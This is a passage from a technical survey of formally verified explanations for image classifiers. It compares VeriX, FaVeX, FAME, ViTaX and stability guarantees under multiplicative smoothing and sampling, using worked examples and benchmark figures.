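The sets {1} and {2, 3} are both minimal, but only {1} is minimum. The gradient of the total is $(2, 1, 1)$ for every input, so the saliency map is perfectly stable. The map ranks feature 1 highest, but it doesn't show that feature 1 is enough by itself, or that features 2 and 3 are enough without it.

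### Freeing one feature at a time

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) finds minimal sets with an ordinary label verifier. It starts with every feature fixed and goes through them one by one. At each step, the verifier checks whether the label could change if the current feature and all those already freed varied within the range. If the label can't change, the feature is freed. Otherwise, the feature stays fixed as part of the explanation, and the verifier supplies an altered image with a different label.

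One pass is enough, because if freeing a feature can change the label early in the pass, it can also change the label later, when more features are free. But the order determines which minimal set the method finds. In the example, freeing feature 1 leaves a total of at least 2, so feature 1 stays free. Features 2 and 3 then both have to stay fixed, which gives {2, 3}. The reverse order frees features 3 and 2, which gives {1}.

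Wu and colleagues therefore free the least sensitive features first. To measure sensitivity, they change one pixel at a time and record how much the confidence in the predicted class falls. On MNIST, with ε at 5 percent of the pixel range, explanations averaged 181 of the 784 pixels with this order, compared with 294 with a random order. Each took about three minutes to compute. For traffic signs, with ε at only 0.5 percent, the averages were 357 and 384 pixels, and each explanation took about 14 minutes.

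These results depend on a complete verifier. A faster, incomplete verifier reduced the time per digit from 175 to 106 seconds, but the average explanation grew to 331 pixels. The explanation has to include any feature that the verifier can't prove is safe to leave out, so it remains sufficient but may no longer be minimal.

Wu and colleagues also compare their results with Anchors, a sampling method that selects whole segments of a picture. Its explanations for digits averaged 495 pixels. When they kept those pixels and overlaid the rest with 1,000 other images, the label stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 explanations. They list their own explanations as 100 percent robust, but only to changes of up to 5 percent per pixel. Overlaying another image is a much larger change, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

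The highlighted pixels often don't look like a heatmap of the object. For a handwritten "2", the explanation includes dark background pixels, because white strokes there could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". These pixels help show what the decision requires, but they make the explanation harder to judge by eye.

The guarantee is also easy to overstate, because the proof keeps the highlighted pixels at their original values. For a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centerline, Wu and colleagues suggest that the explanations cover modest changes in brightness due to the weather, but those changes also affect the highlighted pixels.

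### Larger networks and unresolved pixels

A digit image with 784 pixels can require 784 verifier calls, each of which may be slow. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes the successor, VeriX+, which speeds this up by trying to free whole batches of features and halving a batch when the check fails. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) adds further shortcuts in a tool called FaVeX, which stops using batches once a single feature fails the check. When FaVeX looks for an altered image with a different label, it starts from an image that nearly changed the label in the previous search and varies only the newly freed feature.

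On a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLUs, explanations took 518 seconds when features were checked one by one, 345 seconds when they were checked in batches, and 26 seconds with FaVeX. All three methods used the same feature order and highlighted 352 features on average, compared with 737 for the original VeriX order. FaVeX ranks each feature by a proven lower bound on the gap between the predicted class's score and the next-highest score when only that feature varies.

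De Palma and colleagues say that earlier work could compute provably minimal sets only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On their largest network, with about 230,000, the standard procedure never found an altered image with a different label, even after hours on each image. When the verifier times out on a feature, they therefore put it in a separate "unknown" group and let it vary in all later checks. This lets more features change at once, which makes it easier to find an altered image with a different label.

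For three MNIST digits, this reduced the average time from about four hours to 74 minutes. The average explanation had 457 pixels instead of 452, and the method found label-changing images for 207 of those pixels. The table shows how FaVeX's results change with network size. Results for the two small networks use the standard definition, while those for the two large ones include the unknown features in the explanation.

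| ReLUs | Images | Range ε | Features in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 MNIST digits | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 100 MNIST digits | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 10 MNIST digits | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 3 MNIST digits | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 3 CIFAR-10 photographs | 16/255 | 733 | 109 minutes |

For the largest network, the explanation covers more than half of a digit. Both large networks were trained in a way that makes them easier to verify, so ordinary networks of the same size would probably be harder to explain with this method.

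The new definition is also weaker than minimality. An altered image that changes both a highlighted pixel and unknown pixels doesn't show that the highlighted pixel is needed when the unknown ones stay fixed. In the paper's nine-feature example, the standard procedure proves that feature 8 can vary along with features 1 to 5. The new procedure frees the same five features but puts feature 8 in the explanation. This contradicts the paper's definition, under which the verifier shouldn't be able to free any further feature. The explanation is still sufficient, but larger than necessary.

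### A budget instead of an order

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) object that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. A bad order leaves the guarantee valid but can make the set much larger. They avoid the problem by treating the classifier's margin as a budget.

In the three-feature example, the total is 4 and the threshold is 1.5, so the total can fall by at most 2.5 without going below the threshold. Freeing feature 1 can lower the total by 2, and freeing feature 2 or 3 can lower it by 1. Freeing 2 and 3 together can lower it by 2, which is within the limit, but also freeing feature 1 could lower it by 4. The explanation is therefore {1}. The decreases must be added together because freeing any one feature on its own is safe here, but freeing 1 and 2 together is not.

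For a deep network, FAME uses linear bounds like those in label verifiers to calculate the most that freeing each feature could shift the output toward each rival class. Each rival class has its own limit on the total shift, and FAME repeatedly picks the feature whose largest share of any class's limit is smallest. After freeing a batch, it recomputes the bounds with a cap on how many more features may vary. Because the calculated shifts are upper bounds, the result is sufficient but not necessarily minimal. Running VeriX+ afterward can remove more features.

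| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225, 9 s | 224, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160, 57 s | 122, 6 s | 114, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313, 56 s | 333, 5 s | 333, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338, 185 s | 322, 7 s | 322, 138 s |

FAME alone is faster in all four cases, but its sets are smaller in only three. Boumazouza and colleagues still describe the improvement in size as consistent. The fully connected networks have just 20 hidden neurons.

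They also tested a small residual network on CIFAR-10, where VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. Recomputing the bounds raised the average number of freed pixels from 5.5 to 476 out of 1,024, in about 32 minutes per image. The full procedure ends with a step that can only free more pixels, yet they report only 241 freed pixels for it. The two figures can't come from the same runs, so it is unclear how small these explanations are.

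### Highlighted features that may vary

Some formal explanations highlight features with nearly the opposite meaning. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. In their tool, ViTaX, the user names the dangerous class. ViTaX ranks features by their influence on a change to that class, then finds the longest run of top-ranked features that can all vary by up to ε without causing that change while the remaining features stay fixed.

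In the three-feature example, with "no" as the dangerous answer, ViTaX would highlight feature 1. Varying feature 1 alone leaves a total of at least 2, while varying features 1 and 2 together can lower it to 1. This proves that {2, 3} is sufficient but doesn't show whether feature 1 is. The highlighted features are influential but can't cause the dangerous error by themselves.

The search repeatedly halves the ranked list, so a digit image needs about ten verifier calls instead of 784. Wang and colleagues tested the method on digits, letters, traffic signs and aircraft taxiing, and reported fidelity more than 30 percent higher than with existing methods.

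### Adding features back to the picture

"Stability" can also mean that the prediction stays the same when more of the picture is revealed. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, set all features outside the explanation to zero. In their example, a vision transformer still classifies a photograph as "goldfish" when given only the quarter that SHAP scores highest, but adding one more patch changes the prediction to "axolotl".

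Write $m$ for a mask with 1 for every selected feature and 0 for the rest, and $x \odot m$ for the masked image. The selection is stable with radius $r$ if

$$\mathrm{label}(x \odot m') = \mathrm{label}(x \odot m)$$

for every mask $m'$ that adds at most $r$ features to $m$. This is *hard stability*. A set that is sufficient for all pixel values from 0 to 1 is stable for every radius, because each hidden pixel is either at its original value or at zero. The reverse isn't true, since masking never tests the values in between.

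The patches in the goldfish example measure 28 by 28 pixels, so the picture has 64 of them. With 16 selected, there are $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion, ways to add others. Xue and colleagues avoid checking them one by one by smoothing the classifier. They average its class probabilities over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. A newly added feature can affect only the share λ of the masks that keep it, so it changes each averaged probability by at most λ. If the top two probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the label is safe for up to

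$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

added features.

Even at full confidence, this radius can't exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, so certifying ten added patches requires a λ of at most 0.05. With 16 selected patches, the smoothed classifier would then receive fewer than one patch on average, which is hardly enough for a confident prediction. As with the randomized smoothing of saliency maps, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

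Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, instead estimate the share of possible additions that preserve the prediction, which they call the stability rate. They draw $N$ random additions of up to $r$ features and count how many keep the label. This *soft stability* needs no smoothing and works for any classifier. To estimate the rate to within $t$, with error probability α, it is enough to take

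$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2t^2}.$$

If $t$ and α are both 0.05, this means 738 samples, regardless of the size of the image.

If every sample keeps the label, $N \ge \ln\alpha / \ln(1-t)$ samples are enough to conclude that at most a share $t$ of the additions changes it. For the same values, this takes 59 samples. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, but it allows exceptions. In the goldfish example, as many as 923 of the 18,473 ways to add up to three patches could still change the label. Running the classifier on all 18,473 is feasible for a single image and would prove hard stability without smoothing.

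In one of their examples, a vision transformer recognizes a loggerhead turtle from the features LIME selects, but adding three more features changes its answer to "coral reef". They also show that LIME and SHAP can select largely the same features and still have very different stability rates. They report that sampling gives stronger guarantees than the earlier smoothing method, and that mild smoothing raises the stability rate but slightly lowers accuracy.

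The rate can be high even when small additions often change the label. With 48 unselected patches, about 94 percent of the additions of up to three patches contain exactly three. Even if all 48 single-patch additions changed the label, the rate would fall by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The rates for smaller radii would show these failures.

### What each guarantee covers

| Guarantee | What stays fixed | What varies | What the method establishes | Reported scale |
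|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention robustness | the kind of change, such as uniform darkening | its one or two parameters | every class's map stays within δ of the expected map | 31 of 60 problems settled at 800 neurons, 4 at 14,824 |
| Sufficient explanation | the highlighted features | all other features, by up to ε each | the label can't change | about 230,000 ReLUs, over an hour per image |
| ViTaX | the features not highlighted | the highlighted features, by up to ε each | the label can't change to the chosen class | image classifiers for digits, letters and traffic signs |
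| Hard stability | the selected features, which stay visible | up to $r$ hidden features become visible | the smoothed classifier's label can't change | vision transformer |
| Soft stability | the selected features, which stay visible | random additions of up to $r$ features | an estimated share of additions keeps the label | vision transformer |

Only attention robustness covers changes that move or darken the whole image. The other guarantees concern the label directly, so an edge detector can't satisfy them just by producing stable outlines.

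### A sufficient set of snow

In the three-premise argument from the previous section, sufficiency supports the claim that the highlighted features determine the output, but it doesn't show that they are proper evidence. For the bright-pixel classifier, which answers "wolf" if any pixel exceeds 0.8, either of the two snow pixels is a minimal sufficient set by itself. A verifier would prove that one snow pixel guarantees the answer "wolf", but a person would still have to recognize the pixel as snow.

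An explanation can also look reassuring when another valid explanation would expose a flaw in the classifier. In the three-feature example, let feature 1 be the snow and features 2 and 3 the wolf's ears. Freeing the snow first gives an explanation that contains only the ears. The ears are provably sufficient, but so is the snow alone. A husky in snow, with ear values of 0, has a total of 2, so the classifier would call it a wolf.

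An engineer who has an outline of the animal can use two verifier calls to test whether the classifier relies on the background. The first lets only the background vary, and the second lets only the animal vary. If the label can't change in the second test, the background alone determines it within that range. The range has to be wide enough to make the animal unrecognizable, or the label may stay the same just because the changes are too small. If the label does change, the classifier may still rely on the background, because the altered pixels may be meaningless noise rather than another animal.

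### Do the sets stay the same for nearby images?

Kwiatkowska and Zhang say that, intuitively, an explanation should stay the same when the input changes slightly. This is an expectation rather than a measured result, and nobody appears to have published measurements of how much the sufficient sets for nearby images overlap.

If only free features change, the definition guarantees that a sufficient set stays sufficient over a smaller range. Suppose a set is sufficient for changes of up to ε, and the free features of a new image differ from the original by at most η. The same set is then sufficient for changes of up to ε − η around the new image, because all those images were in the original range. The definition gives no such guarantee if the highlighted features change too.

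A small change to the input can completely change the set of features that an algorithm reports. If the two snow pixels have values of 1 and 0.99, an algorithm that frees the least sensitive features first leaves the brighter pixel as the explanation. Swapping the values changes each pixel by 0.01 and makes the other pixel the explanation, although the label stays the same and both proofs are correct.

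A verifier could check a chosen set of pixels across a range of lighting instead of computing a new explanation for each image. The darkening β would become another input to the network, the highlighted pixels would darken as it increased, and the free pixels would vary as before. This would be an ordinary label property, with no tolerance δ. In the three-feature example, feature 1 remains sufficient as long as β is below 0.25. If all three features darken together, the label stays the same until β reaches 0.625. The saliency map stays at $(2, 1, 1)$ throughout.
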